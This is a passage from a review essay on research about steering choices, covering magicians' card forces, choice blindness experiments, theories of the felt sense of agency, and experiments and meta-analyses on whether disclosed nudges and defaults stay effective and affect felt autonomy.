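People in the second group should have rated their impact at zero. Eleven of the 44 had forgotten the announcement and thought they had picked Paris themselves, but even excluding those eleven, the ratings were a poor guide to real influence. The best measure of the trick's effect is therefore the gap of about 17 points between the groups, not the score of 61.8.

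The freedom ratings also need careful interpretation. In both outcome forces, the researchers asked how free people felt to cut or touch the cards they wanted. People really were free to do that, so their high scores were accurate. They gave much lower scores for whether the cut or touch had any effect, which was the illusory part.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists in Sweden tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*). They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. People pointed out only 13% of these switches. After most of the other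 switches, people explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations were as certain, specific and emotional as those people gave for their real choices.

Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness* and also found it with consumer goods. In Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), people choosing by taste or smell detected no more than a third of switches.

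Detection rates depend heavily on whether researchers count only immediate objections or ask participants afterwards whether they noticed. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* used both methods, as did *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), the most serious challenge to the original finding.

| | Detected at the time | Detected when asked afterwards |
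|---|---|---|
| Faces (2005) | 13% | – |
| Adolescents | 9.5–11.1% | 54.8–57.8% |
| Younger children choosing toys | 50.9% | 52.7–54.4% |
| Older children choosing toys | 51.6–62.9% | 56.5–72.6% |
| Adults judging photographs (2025) | 56.4% | 84.5% |

In the experiment with photographs, Grassi and colleagues had 41 people choose the more beautiful picture in each of 30 pairs. In eight trials, the researchers then showed people the rejected picture for five seconds on a computer and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the researchers told people that some pictures had been switched and asked them to find those pairs on a sheet showing all 30. People either reported at the time or identified later all but 7% of the switches, and they rarely picked out a pair that had not been switched.

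Ten people said nothing during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight switches. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons. One participant reacted to the first two switches with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then justified the picture anyway. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

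Grassi and colleagues found that people's pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. This is some evidence that people didn't just work out the switches afterwards by asking themselves which picture they would have preferred. Wider pupils are a sign of surprise or arousal, but they don't prove that a person consciously noticed.

These results do not show that the participants in 2005 had noticed too. Grassi and colleagues used more switches and gave people plenty of time to look. Johansson and colleagues used a skilful trick with physical photographs, which gave people little reason to doubt that they were holding the one they had picked. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had confirmed the effect and that people had not just been afraid to speak up. But the 13% figure is a poor estimate of how many people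 notice a switch, because people can notice one without objecting.

In a later experiment by the Swedish group, published in 2014, people who had received the face they rejected then rated it as more attractive, and chose it more often when they saw the same pair again. This is harder to explain by silence alone, because someone who had noticed the switch and kept quiet would have no obvious reason to do either. However, Pailhès and colleagues found no such change with holidays, as people who got Paris through equivoque liked it no more than people who had simply been given it. They suggest that the difference may come from having to explain the choice, which they did not ask anyone to do. If so, a person might notice a switch, defend the wrong face to avoid a fuss, and talk themselves into liking it.

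The Swedish group also applied the method to moral and political attitudes. In one experiment, the researchers secretly changed people's answers on a political survey, and people accepted and endorsed the altered result. The researchers reported that this shifted voting intentions. In another, people argued against moral positions they had stated moments earlier. These findings matter more than those about faces because people care about their politics and may act on them. But people may have noticed the changes here too without saying so, an objection that Grassi and colleagues tested only on photographs and faces.

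### Why people feel like the author of a choice

These tricks depend on people being unable to observe directly what causes their choices. The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in 1999 that people instead infer the causes from cues. According to their theory, people feel that they willed an action if they thought about it just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and no other cause stands out (Wegner 2004).

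The riffle force satisfies all three conditions. The spectator thinks of the ten of hearts and then names it, and the extra fraction of a second for which the card is visible is too short to be noticed as another possible cause. In the face experiment, the person wants one of two faces, receives a face from that pair, and has no reason to suspect the experimenter of sleight of hand.

Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that Wegner meant only that the feeling of willing an action is an unreliable guide to its cause. Critics sometimes take Wegner to mean that conscious intentions never cause anything, which Marvan considers a misreading. A spectator's intention to name a card causes them to name it, even if the magician influenced which card they had in mind.

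If the feeling is an inference, people should also sometimes lack it when they have acted or chosen for themselves. In 1853, Michael Faraday investigated séances at which tables seemed to move by themselves, and found that the sitters were pushing the tables without feeling it. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. They evidently relied partly on what their hand had done to judge whether the result was theirs.

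The *sense of agency*, unlike the sense of autonomy, is only a feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) divides it into three levels: the decision, the bodily action and the outcome. A man who rings a doorbell because his boss told him to may feel that he moved his finger and made the bell ring, but not that ringing it was his decision.

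Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, applies these levels to forcing. In a decision force, the spectator really chooses a card and names it, and the magician has changed only the odds. In the criss-cross force, the spectator decides where to cut and moves their own hand, but the cut doesn't determine the card. In equivoque, the spectator touches something, and the magician then decides what the touch means. Toida suggests that the genuine parts of the process make the rest feel genuine too.

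This proposal, like Kong's, is theoretical, and neither paper reports an experiment to test it. Toida says the account would be wrong if people's feeling of having made a decision always fell in proportion to how strongly someone had influenced them, whatever the technique. The existing experiments can't settle this because they used different forces and asked different questions.

### Repetition, stakes and finding out

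Most of these experiments steered people once or a few times, and the exceptions suggest that steering gets harder to conceal with repetition. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 35% of first switches and 47% of third ones. Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment reported the first switch, and reports became more common with further switches. When Pailhès and colleagues performed equivoque three times in a row on 50 people, nobody worked out the trick, but they felt less free each time. They may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what, which would be a problem for anyone who had to steer the same people for years.

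The choices also had low stakes. A playing card is worth nothing to the spectator, and no one travelled to Paris as a result of their choice. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher for correct answers, and this made no clear difference to how many switches they reported. But this is a small incentive, and people might check more carefully if they were choosing a flat or a surgeon.

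Participants also had little reason to be wary. People in the criss-cross and equivoque experiments knew the study involved magic tricks, but they had nothing to lose by being fooled. Those who kept quiet about switched photographs mostly trusted that the experimenter had a reason. A tenant who caught her landlord switching the paint she had ordered would probably be less accepting.

Researchers have collected very little evidence on how people feel after learning they were steered. In the forcing experiments, they asked about freedom and control before explaining the trick, and the experiments that measure anger at discovered influence use methods other than forcing. Pailhès and colleagues did measure surprise after a partial reveal, in which they showed people a written prediction of the card or holiday destination they would end up with. Average surprise was about 53 out of 100 in the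 card experiment. After the holiday experiment, some people said the experimenter must have guessed Paris because it was the obvious choice. That explanation let them keep believing that they had made the choice, although the prediction should have made them suspicious.

The closest thing to a measure of autonomy after discovery comes from the 19 people who worked out the trick in the numbered-card version of the criss-cross force. They felt less in control of the card than people who had not worked it out, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how free they had felt to cut the deck. Toida's account would predict this, since they still chose where to cut even though they did not choose the card. But because they worked out the trick themselves, they may have differed from the others to begin with, and they had lost control over only one playing card.

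## Experiments on whether a nudge still works once it is disclosed

In a 2009 article on the ethics of nudging, the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". He also thought that most nudges were acceptable only if people kept control over their behaviour, and he wanted to ensure that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* that these two claims imply a trade-off, because the openness that makes a nudge ethical would also make it less effective.

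Bovens did not test his conjecture, but many researchers have since done so. Most of them compare people who get a nudge with people who get the same nudge and a message disclosing it. If the disclosed nudge works equally well, nobody who uses nudges can claim that secrecy is necessary. Otherwise, people who disclose their nudges will have less influence than people who hide them.

### What a disclosure can contain

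A message about a nudge can tell people that it is there, what it is for, how it works or who set it up. *Unpacking transparency in nudging* (2026) compared several of these messages. Its 1,916 participants chose a main course from an imaginary cafeteria menu, with a chance of winning a voucher for the dish. One version of the menu was plain. The others promoted vegetarian dishes by calling them "chef's choice", putting them in a separate frame and showing sustainability scores. Most of these menus also carried a disclosure.

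| Menu | Disclosure | Chose a sustainable dish |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 33% |
| Nudge | None | 45% |
| Nudge, presence disclosed | "We use behavioural insights to steer your choice" | 40% |
| Nudge, purpose disclosed | The same, plus "towards more sustainable dishes" | 47% |
| Nudge, mechanism disclosed | That the menu made some dishes stand out, and how | 49% |
| Nudge, all of these disclosed | All of the above | 52% |

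The analysis behind these percentages includes everyone who saw the plain menu but only 704 of the 1,561 people who saw a nudged one. The 704 presumably passed the survey's checks on whether they had noticed the nudge and the message. Dropping inattentive people from some groups and not others can distort a comparison, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

None of the messages changed the nudge's effect by a statistically significant amount, but this does not prove that they had no influence. Using the full sample, the researchers also tested whether the effect of each disclosed nudge was within 7.6 percentage points of the undisclosed nudge's effect. Only the nudge with the message about the mechanism clearly met this standard. Disclosing just the nudge's presence seems to have reduced its effect by about 5 points, with a 90% interval from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase.

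In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the field, Michaelsen (2024) proposes that a disclosure meant to protect people from manipulation should tell them at least that a nudge is present and what it is for. The disclosures in some of the best-known experiments don't meet this standard. Those experiments can still show whether a particular message weakens a nudge, but not whether an ethically adequate disclosure would.

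### Defaults that survived disclosure

Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal (2015) ran one of the first tests. They asked people to complete an advance directive, a document stating which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the form's default before they chose and others afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups. However, the directives were hypothetical and did not affect anyone's treatment.

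In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they wanted to give to a climate fund. The fund would buy carbon emission permits so that polluters couldn't use them. Most students saw a button for giving €8, and had to press another button if they wanted to give a different amount. Some of them also read that this default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

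| | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default, no disclosure | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, influence disclosed | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, purpose disclosed | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, both disclosed | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly. Disclosure also didn't make students angrier or more likely to see the default as a threat to their freedom, and those who were prone to reactance responded to disclosure much like the others. But each group had only about 40 people. Going by the averages and the spread of the gifts, telling students about the influence could have raised the average gift by up to about 50 cents or lowered it by up to about €2, which is more than the default had added. The experiment therefore can't rule out that Bovens was right about that message.

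In *Managing Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar summarize a series of experiments they published in 2016. In one, they offered people hot chocolate that came either with or without whipped cream by default. Some of them saw a sign saying that people tend to choose the default and explaining why this one was in place, for instance to get them to choose a healthier drink. People overwhelmingly took the default, whether or not they had seen the sign.

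In another experiment, people chose energy-saving features for an imaginary apartment. The landlord had included the features by default, either to help the environment or to get a tax break for himself, and he disclosed this before or after people chose. People thought the default was more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again if he told them beforehand, even when his motive was selfish. The disclosure did not affect their choices.

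Disclosure sometimes weakens a nudge. In a related apartment experiment by Steffel and colleagues, disclosure made people choose fewer luxury features, though not fewer environmental ones. Michaelsen found only one experiment with real stakes in which disclosure weakened a default. In that experiment, Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög gave people a bonus of 50 cents and set a default of donating part of it. Disclosure reduced the share of people who donated from 62% to 50%. In another experiment, researchers tried to push people towards a risky lottery by telling them what others had chosen, and disclosing this nudge also weakened it.

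### Disclosures that made a default stronger

Yavor Paunov and his colleagues have repeatedly found that disclosure makes defaults more effective. In one experiment, reported in *Ethical defaults*, Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) told 311 people online that they would be paid for five minutes' work and could choose the length of their study. The researchers wanted them to choose the study lasting five to seven minutes, which meant working longer than they were paid for. Without a default, 22% chose it, compared with 49% when the researchers preselected it without explanation.

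Telling people how defaults generally affect choices raised this to 60%, which was not a significant increase. Telling them which study the researchers wanted them to choose raised it to 84%, and telling them why raised it to 85%. People rated the explanation of the purpose as the strongest argument for the default.

Similarly, in the Rotterdam donation and cafeteria menu experiments, messages that told people only that something might be influencing them did worse than messages that gave a reason for it, though the differences within each experiment were small enough to be chance. This makes sense, since people have grounds for suspicion when they are told about an influence but given no reason to go along with it.

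Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, then tested whether it matters why someone discloses a nudge. They ran two experiments with a similar task. Some people read that the researchers were explaining the default because the law required it, and others read that the researchers were doing so voluntarily.

| Kept the default | No disclosure of purpose | Disclosure required by law | Voluntary disclosure |
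|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (198 people) | 61% | 57% | 94% |
| Experiment 2 (163 people) | 44% | 53% | 71% |

In the first experiment, the voluntary message was in large print with a bright frame, and far more people understood it. The second experiment made both messages equally prominent, so its smaller gap of 19 points is the fairer estimate, though it was only just statistically significant. If the gap is real, it creates a difficulty for regulators, because people seem to reward a company for volunteering the information, and a company can't earn that reward by obeying a law that requires disclosure.

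These increases are probably a poor guide to what would happen outside research. The researchers set the default and benefited when people kept it. Michaelsen notes that participants from online panels depend on researchers to approve their work, and sometimes to pay them, so they have reason to be obliging once they know what a researcher wants. An electricity company that explained its ticked box could not count on the same goodwill. Some disclosures were also close to requests. In a 2020 experiment by Paunov's group, one message had an effect even without a default, and this effect was nominally larger than that of the default alone. Michaelsen calls a nudge with such a message a "double nudge".

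### What 23 publications add up to

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Across the 55 effects that concerned what people chose, disclosed nudges had slightly more influence on average than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. If half of people kept an undisclosed default, about 55% would keep a disclosed one. The other 62 effects concerned perceptions, reactions and intentions, and disclosure made no clear difference to these.

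The result for choices contradicts Bovens, but it is weak evidence that disclosure helps, because the estimate depends heavily on the method and on which studies are included.

| Effect of disclosure on choices | Standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 effects | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Corrected for publication bias: PET | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Corrected for publication bias: PEESE | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
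| Corrected for publication bias: selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Preregistered tests | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Tests without preregistration | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Field experiments | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

Small studies tended to report larger benefits than big ones, which often means that small studies with disappointing results were not published. PET and PEESE use this tendency to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and both put the effect slightly below zero. The selection model instead estimates how a result's statistical significance affected its chance of being published. It more than triples the effect, which implies that significant results are under-represented. That is conceivable in a field where researchers welcome the finding that disclosure does no harm. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues cite research suggesting that this model does better when results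 vary as widely as they do here. But the corrected estimates range from −0.09 to 0.40, so it is hard to be confident even that the effect is positive.

The average of 0.04 in preregistered tests is probably more trustworthy than the 0.16 in the others, because preregistration should make it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results. But the difference could be due to chance, and only seven of the 23 publications had preregistered their hypotheses.

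Some experiments also included a group that received no nudge. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues used these groups as a baseline and found no difference between how much disclosed and undisclosed nudges changed people's choices.

The positive average also depends heavily on particular studies. The average effect was 0.05 or less in experiments about health, the environment or helping others, but 0.23 in a leftover category that includes most of the work by Paunov's group. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues suspect that disclosures asking people to help the researchers inflated the larger figure.

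Finally, 88% of the 117 effects concern defaults, and only two come from the field, both from a Dutch study of takeaway food. Michaelsen also counts the hot chocolate experiment and a study of snacks at a train station as field experiments, and disclosure made no difference in those either. But people have little reason to resent a nudge towards a healthier snack, and they might react differently to a default on a mortgage or an organ donor form.

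The evidence that disclosure doesn't make nudges much less effective is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more effective. Across dozens of experiments, disclosure rarely reduced a default's influence by much. Michaelsen argues that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, the objection would have shown up in these experiments, which seems right when the stakes are low.

### Why a default can work in the open

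Inertia and suggestion, the two usual explanations for why people keep defaults, lead to different predictions about disclosure. A disclosure message might weaken inertia by making people stop and think about a box they would otherwise have skipped. But it should strengthen a suggestion, because it turns a hint into an explicit recommendation. If both happen, they could roughly cancel out.

There is some evidence that people take defaults as suggestions. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein found in 2006 that people could tell that whoever set a default wanted them to choose it. In a 2012 experiment by Dhingra and colleagues, 71% of students noticed an undisclosed default, and most recognised it as an attempt to influence them. Many people therefore recognised the influence without being told about it, at least in experiments that asked them to make a single choice. However, an experiment on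 contributions to a shared fund found no sign that the default worked as a recommendation, so people may not always take defaults as suggestions.

Steffel and colleagues propose another mechanism. They think people treat the default as a reference point and focus on its advantages and on reasons for keeping it, instead of comparing the options evenly. Knowing about the default doesn't help, because people don't know how to stop thinking this way. To test this, Steffel and colleagues had people list reasons for preferring the default or its alternative before they chose, which made defaults less influential.

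People may also keep a disclosed default because they agree with its goal. This would explain why disclosure put people off luxury features but not environmental ones. Someone who already wants renewable electricity has no reason to change her choice when she learns that the company wants her to buy it. Michaelsen suspects that people's response to disclosure depends largely on how well the nudge fits their values, but few experiments have tested this.

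These explanations have different implications for actual autonomy. A customer who reads the company's reason and agrees with it has chosen for herself. But if the ticked box still skews her judgement in a way she can't correct, disclosure makes the company more honest without giving her more control. Either could produce the same percentage of people who keep the box ticked. Prompting people to think about both options may therefore protect them better than disclosure does.

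### Whether people take in the message

A disclosure can't weaken a nudge if nobody reads it. Michaelsen found several experiments in which about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge or the message. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen, de Vet and Adriaanse, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default, and just under 60% did when a message pointed it out. Many people in the disclosed group therefore knew no more about the default than people who hadn't been told. Awareness was higher in both experiments by Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, where about 85% of people noticed the default, whatever message they saw.

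Michaelsen distinguishes telling people about a nudge from their being aware of it. The experiments show fairly consistently that telling people does little to weaken a default's effect. A few suggest that people who are aware of the nudge behave much the same as those who are not, but most researchers did not establish who was aware.

Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, looked at how long people took to decide, which may partly reflect how carefully they read. According to The Decision Lab's *When Nudges Speak Up*, 623 people each decided online how much of €10 to donate to charity. For some, the default was €10, and the researchers disclosed this to part of that group. On average, disclosure did not weaken the default's effect. People who took longer to decide were more likely to keep the default if it was disclosed, but those among them who were prone to reactance abandoned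 it more often.

So an average near zero can hide opposite responses, which is a reason not to assume that everyone is indifferent to disclosure. But this evidence is weaker than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the researchers did not control who decided slowly. Slow deciders may have read the message more carefully, found the decision harder or cared more about the charity, and each of these could affect what they gave.

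### Nudges that have little to lose

Disclosure can weaken a nudge only if the nudge has some effect, and researchers disagree about how much effect nudges have on average. A large 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues supported nudging, especially nudges that change how a choice is structured, such as defaults. Maier and colleagues replied that no evidence for nudging remained after they adjusted for publication bias. In another reply, Szaszi and colleagues argued that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects. Nudges also tend to have smaller effects in government programmes than in academic experiments.

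Finding that disclosure does not weaken a nudge counts against Bovens only to the extent that the nudge was working, which is a concern mainly for nudges other than defaults. In one vaccination study, disclosure did not weaken three nudges, but none of them had increased people's intention to get vaccinated. Disclosure also did not weaken the nudge when researchers listed products in order of their carbon footprint, or in *Being transparent about personalization* (2025), which tested prompts towards healthier food in online shopping. The default experiments are a better test because in several of them the default clearly changed what people chose. It roughly doubled both the average climate donation and the share of people who chose the longer study.

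## How free nudged people expect to feel, and how free they say they feel

A default can still influence people's choices after it is disclosed and leave them feeling pressured. Researchers therefore can't tell how free people feel from how many keep the default, and have had to ask them. People who read a description of a default tend to expect it to reduce their autonomy somewhat, whereas people who have just made a choice with one report almost no loss.

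The broadest evidence comes from surveys of at least 1,000 people in each of 18 countries, described in *Behavioral economics and public opinion* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2018). Respondents said whether they approved of 15 policies, including calorie labels in chain restaurants and automatic enrolment with a green electricity supplier, with the option to opt out. In countries such as Germany, Brazil and the United States, strong majorities approved of nudges that seemed to fit most citizens' interests and values and had no illicit purpose. In China, Mexico and South Korea, overwhelming majorities approved of nearly all the nudges. Approval was much lower in Denmark, Hungary and Japan, though usually still above half. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) reports on eight of the 18 countries, of which only Japan lacked strong majority support.

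Approving of a policy is different from feeling free under it. A man may approve of automatic enrolment in green electricity because he wants his neighbours to use it. Sunstein and Reisch found that people's approval of a nudge generally depended on what the nudge steered them toward, rather than on whether they liked nudges as such.

Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, asked about autonomy directly. They gave 800 Americans five pairs of policies. In each pair, the government would arrange either a default or information encouraging the same choice.

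| Policy area | Supported the default | Supported the information |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 57% | 88% |
| Retirement saving | 57% | 88% |
| Paying off credit cards | 41% | 82% |
| Organ donation | 39% | 82% |
| Reusing hotel towels | 61% | 82% |

Respondents also rated how much each policy threatened autonomy, from 0 to 6. Defaults averaged 3.36 and information averaged 1.94. Jung and Mellers found a gap of only 0.12 points between information and other kinds of nudge in a smaller survey of 250 people, but the nudges in that survey dealt with different subjects, so the matched pairs here give a better comparison. Perceived threat accounted statistically for about a quarter of the gap in support. This doesn't prove that people opposed the defaults because they felt threatened, since someone who dislikes a policy for another reason may also call it a threat.

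People may also judge a policy differently when it applies to them. Earlier research found that people thought help with decisions was appropriate for others but an unwanted interference for themselves. Jung and Mellers described some policies as affecting "you" and others as affecting "people", but the wording made no difference to overall support. However, their respondents were only judging descriptions, and none had to decide whether to untick a box.

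### Imagining a default and facing one

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, compared how free people expect to feel when nudged with how free they say they feel. They used the four-item scale, scored from 1 to 5, about whether a choice expresses who the person is.

The same researchers had earlier studied expectations alone. In one experiment, 601 people imagined choosing between conventional electricity and a more expensive mix that was half green. They then read an explanation of how the form had presented the options and rated how autonomous they would have felt. The average rating was 3.72 when the form didn't steer people, 3.74 when it openly urged them to go green, and 3.31 when the green option was already ticked. Participants therefore expected to feel freer with a direct request than with a ticked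 box.

The explanation may have caused part of the drop, because people read in it that the technique usually works without the decision maker being aware of it. In a follow-up with 750 people, expected autonomy under the default was 3.22 when the explanation included that statement and 3.48 when it didn't, compared with 3.65 when there was no default. The difference between 3.22 and 3.48 could be chance, but it would make sense for people to worry more about a nudge after reading that it usually goes unnoticed.

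The main comparison, in 2021, involved 1,322 people taking a short online questionnaire. The researchers asked some of them whether they would do a version that took five minutes longer, for no extra pay. Others only imagined getting this request. For both the real and the imagined request, one group saw no default, one saw the longer version already selected, and one saw it selected and read an explanation of why.

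| | No default | Default, no explanation | Default, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected autonomy, among people who imagined the request | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.69 |
| Chose the longer version, among people who really got the request | 43.4% | 49.5% | 49.3% |

People who imagined choosing with an explained default expected to feel less autonomy than people who imagined choosing with no default, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Expectations for an unexplained default fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Among people who actually made the choice, the autonomy they reported feeling did not differ significantly between the groups, with or without the explanation.

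This comparison has a serious weakness, which Wachner and colleagues acknowledge. The default didn't significantly change what people chose, so there may have been little influence for them to feel. It did seem to work among people who correctly remembered how the question had looked, 61.6% of whom chose the longer version with the unexplained default, compared with 45% without a default. Their autonomy results were the same as in the full sample, but people who remember such details may differ from people who don't.

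In an earlier experiment with 454 people, the same default raised the share choosing the longer version from 45% to 61%, and people still felt no less autonomous. But nobody in that experiment received an explanation, and in the larger one the explained default did not work even among people who remembered the explanation. So Wachner and colleagues showed that people can follow an unexplained default without feeling less free, but not that this holds when people know about the default.

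The evidence for a contrast between expected and experienced autonomy is also weaker than it looks. Wachner and colleagues thought that ratings of real and imagined choices were too different to compare directly, so they compared each nudged group only with the group that had no default in the same setting. Finding a significant drop in one setting but not the other is weaker evidence of a difference than directly testing whether the drops differ. When 451 other people imagined the same request, with an explanation, expected autonomy dropped by 0.16 points, which was not quite significant.

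If the contrast is real, it could have several causes. Wachner and colleagues point to research in which people overestimate how strongly events will affect them and underestimate how well they will cope. Attention could also matter, since people answering questions about a pre-ticked box have little else to think about, while people filling in a form mostly want to finish it. People who only imagine the box also can't untick it to see that it doesn't bind them.

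### Choosing appliances and giving away a bonus

Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström ran three experiments in which the defaults clearly changed choices. The experiments are part of Michaelsen's doctoral thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges* (2021), and their final samples totaled 2,083 people.

In the first two experiments, people imagined moving into a flat and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances. Each green version added between $1 and $7 to the monthly rent. The opt-out group got the green version unless they ticked a box to refuse it, and the opt-in group got the standard version unless they ticked a box for the green one. The active-choice group had no default and had to answer yes or no for every appliance. The third experiment used the same three formats with real money. People received a 20-cent bonus and could keep it or give it to hurricane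 relief.

Afterwards, everyone rated their autonomy on the six-item scale about being in control of the decision and making it deliberately. Scores ran from 1 to 9.

| | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: green appliances chosen | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| Experiment 1: felt autonomy | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Experiment 2: green appliances chosen | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
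| Experiment 2: felt autonomy | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Experiment 3: gave away the bonus | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Experiment 3: felt autonomy | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

The opt-out default had a large effect in every experiment, and the people who faced it never felt less autonomous than the opt-in group. In the second experiment they felt slightly more autonomous, perhaps because the default made it easier to do what they already wanted.

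The researchers then pooled the three experiments and compared the opt-out groups with the active-choice groups. Felt autonomy was 0.04 standard deviations higher in the opt-out groups, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.14 higher. The bottom of that interval is a loss of about a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale, so any average loss was probably tiny. The researchers also looked at how the ratings were spread and found no cluster of unhappy people in the opt-out groups, so these groups don't seem to have included a resentful minority.

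The first experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers excluded people who couldn't say how the form had worked, which removed far more people from the opt-out group and left it with 60, while the other groups had 115 each. Some of those excluded were no doubt careless, but the default may have steered others without their noticing, and those are the people critics of covert nudges worry about. The group sizes were more even in the later experiments, after the researchers had made the instructions clearer.

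People noticed some pressure once money was involved. In the donation experiment, perceived threat to freedom averaged 2.95 out of 9 in the opt-out group and about 2.55 in the other two. But people's objections to how the choice was set up averaged 2.64 with the opt-out default and 2.47 with active choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people seem to have sensed that someone wanted them to donate, but didn't seem to mind.

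### What disclosure did to the ratings

In the second and third experiments, half of the participants read a message before choosing, which said that the format of a choice can influence people and which way this format was likely to influence them. In the apartment experiment, the message made no significant difference to felt autonomy or perceived threat. In the donation experiment, felt autonomy averaged 7.84 with the message and 7.99 without it, while perceived threat averaged 2.85 with the message and 2.51 without it.

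The rise in perceived threat is unsurprising, but the drop in autonomy is poor evidence that people feel less free when they learn about a default. The drop was barely statistically significant, and it came mainly from the active-choice group, which had no default to disclose. Perhaps a warning about influence unsettled people who could see nothing that might be influencing them.

Many people also didn't absorb the message. In the donation experiment, 273 of the 586 people who saw it (47%) failed a question about its content, as did 38% in the apartment experiment. The people who passed are the best test of open steering, although they may have been more careful than average.

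| People who understood the disclosure | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment: green appliances chosen | 7.31 | 4.70 | 4.09 |
| Apartment: felt autonomy | 7.84 | 7.79 | 7.42 |
| Donation: gave away the bonus | 42.6% | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Donation: felt autonomy | 7.95 | 7.64 | 7.95 |

The apartment experiment fills a gap in the work of Wachner and colleagues. People understood that the default would push them towards green appliances, and it did, yet they felt as free as everyone else. However, the rent was imaginary. The donation experiment used real money, but the default had no clear effect on the people who understood the message. So neither experiment tested a default that people understood, clearly followed and paid for with their own money.

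The wider literature also shows little sign that disclosure does harm. In the meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues, disclosure lowered people's satisfaction with their choice by 0.08 standard deviations across six tests and raised unwelcome reactions, such as perceived threat, by 0.05 across 17 tests. Both differences could be due to chance. None of the 17 tests was preregistered.

### Why the ratings hardly moved

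The simplest explanation is that the defaults did not harm autonomy. Refusing took one click, and many people probably liked the cause and went along willingly. The donation results fit this, because people who donated their bonus felt more autonomous than people who kept it, whatever the format.

Because donors felt more autonomous and the default produced more donors, the extra donors could also have masked a loss of felt autonomy, but only a small one. Donors scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on autonomy, and the opt-out group had 18.5 percentage points more donors than the opt-in group. Even if giving caused the whole difference in autonomy, the extra donors would have raised the group's average by only 0.06 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point.

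People may also have had too little at stake to care. The stake was only twenty cents, although that was 40% of what participants earned for the study, and people in a pilot were willing to do several minutes of dull work to keep it. Perceived threat differed between the formats only in the experiment with real money, so people may become more sensitive to steering when it costs them money. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and people did not feel less autonomous with the opt-out default than with the other formats in any of them.

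The main contrary result comes from a weightier but imaginary decision, in which Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2020) had 139 people choose a health insurance plan. With three plans on offer, people who found one already selected scored lower on one of three autonomy subscales than people who found none selected. The other two subscales showed no difference, and with nine plans the effect disappeared. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It could also have produced a false positive, because it made six comparisons (three subscales at two menu sizes). If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people and a real insurance plan, but it is not strong evidence that defaults generally make people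 feel less free.

The third explanation casts the most doubt on these ratings. Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström call it an *autonomy bias*, in which people see themselves as the source of their actions unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. Such a bias would explain why scores were close to 8 out of 9 in every group, and why most people in the card tricks said they had freely chosen a card that the magician had chosen for them.

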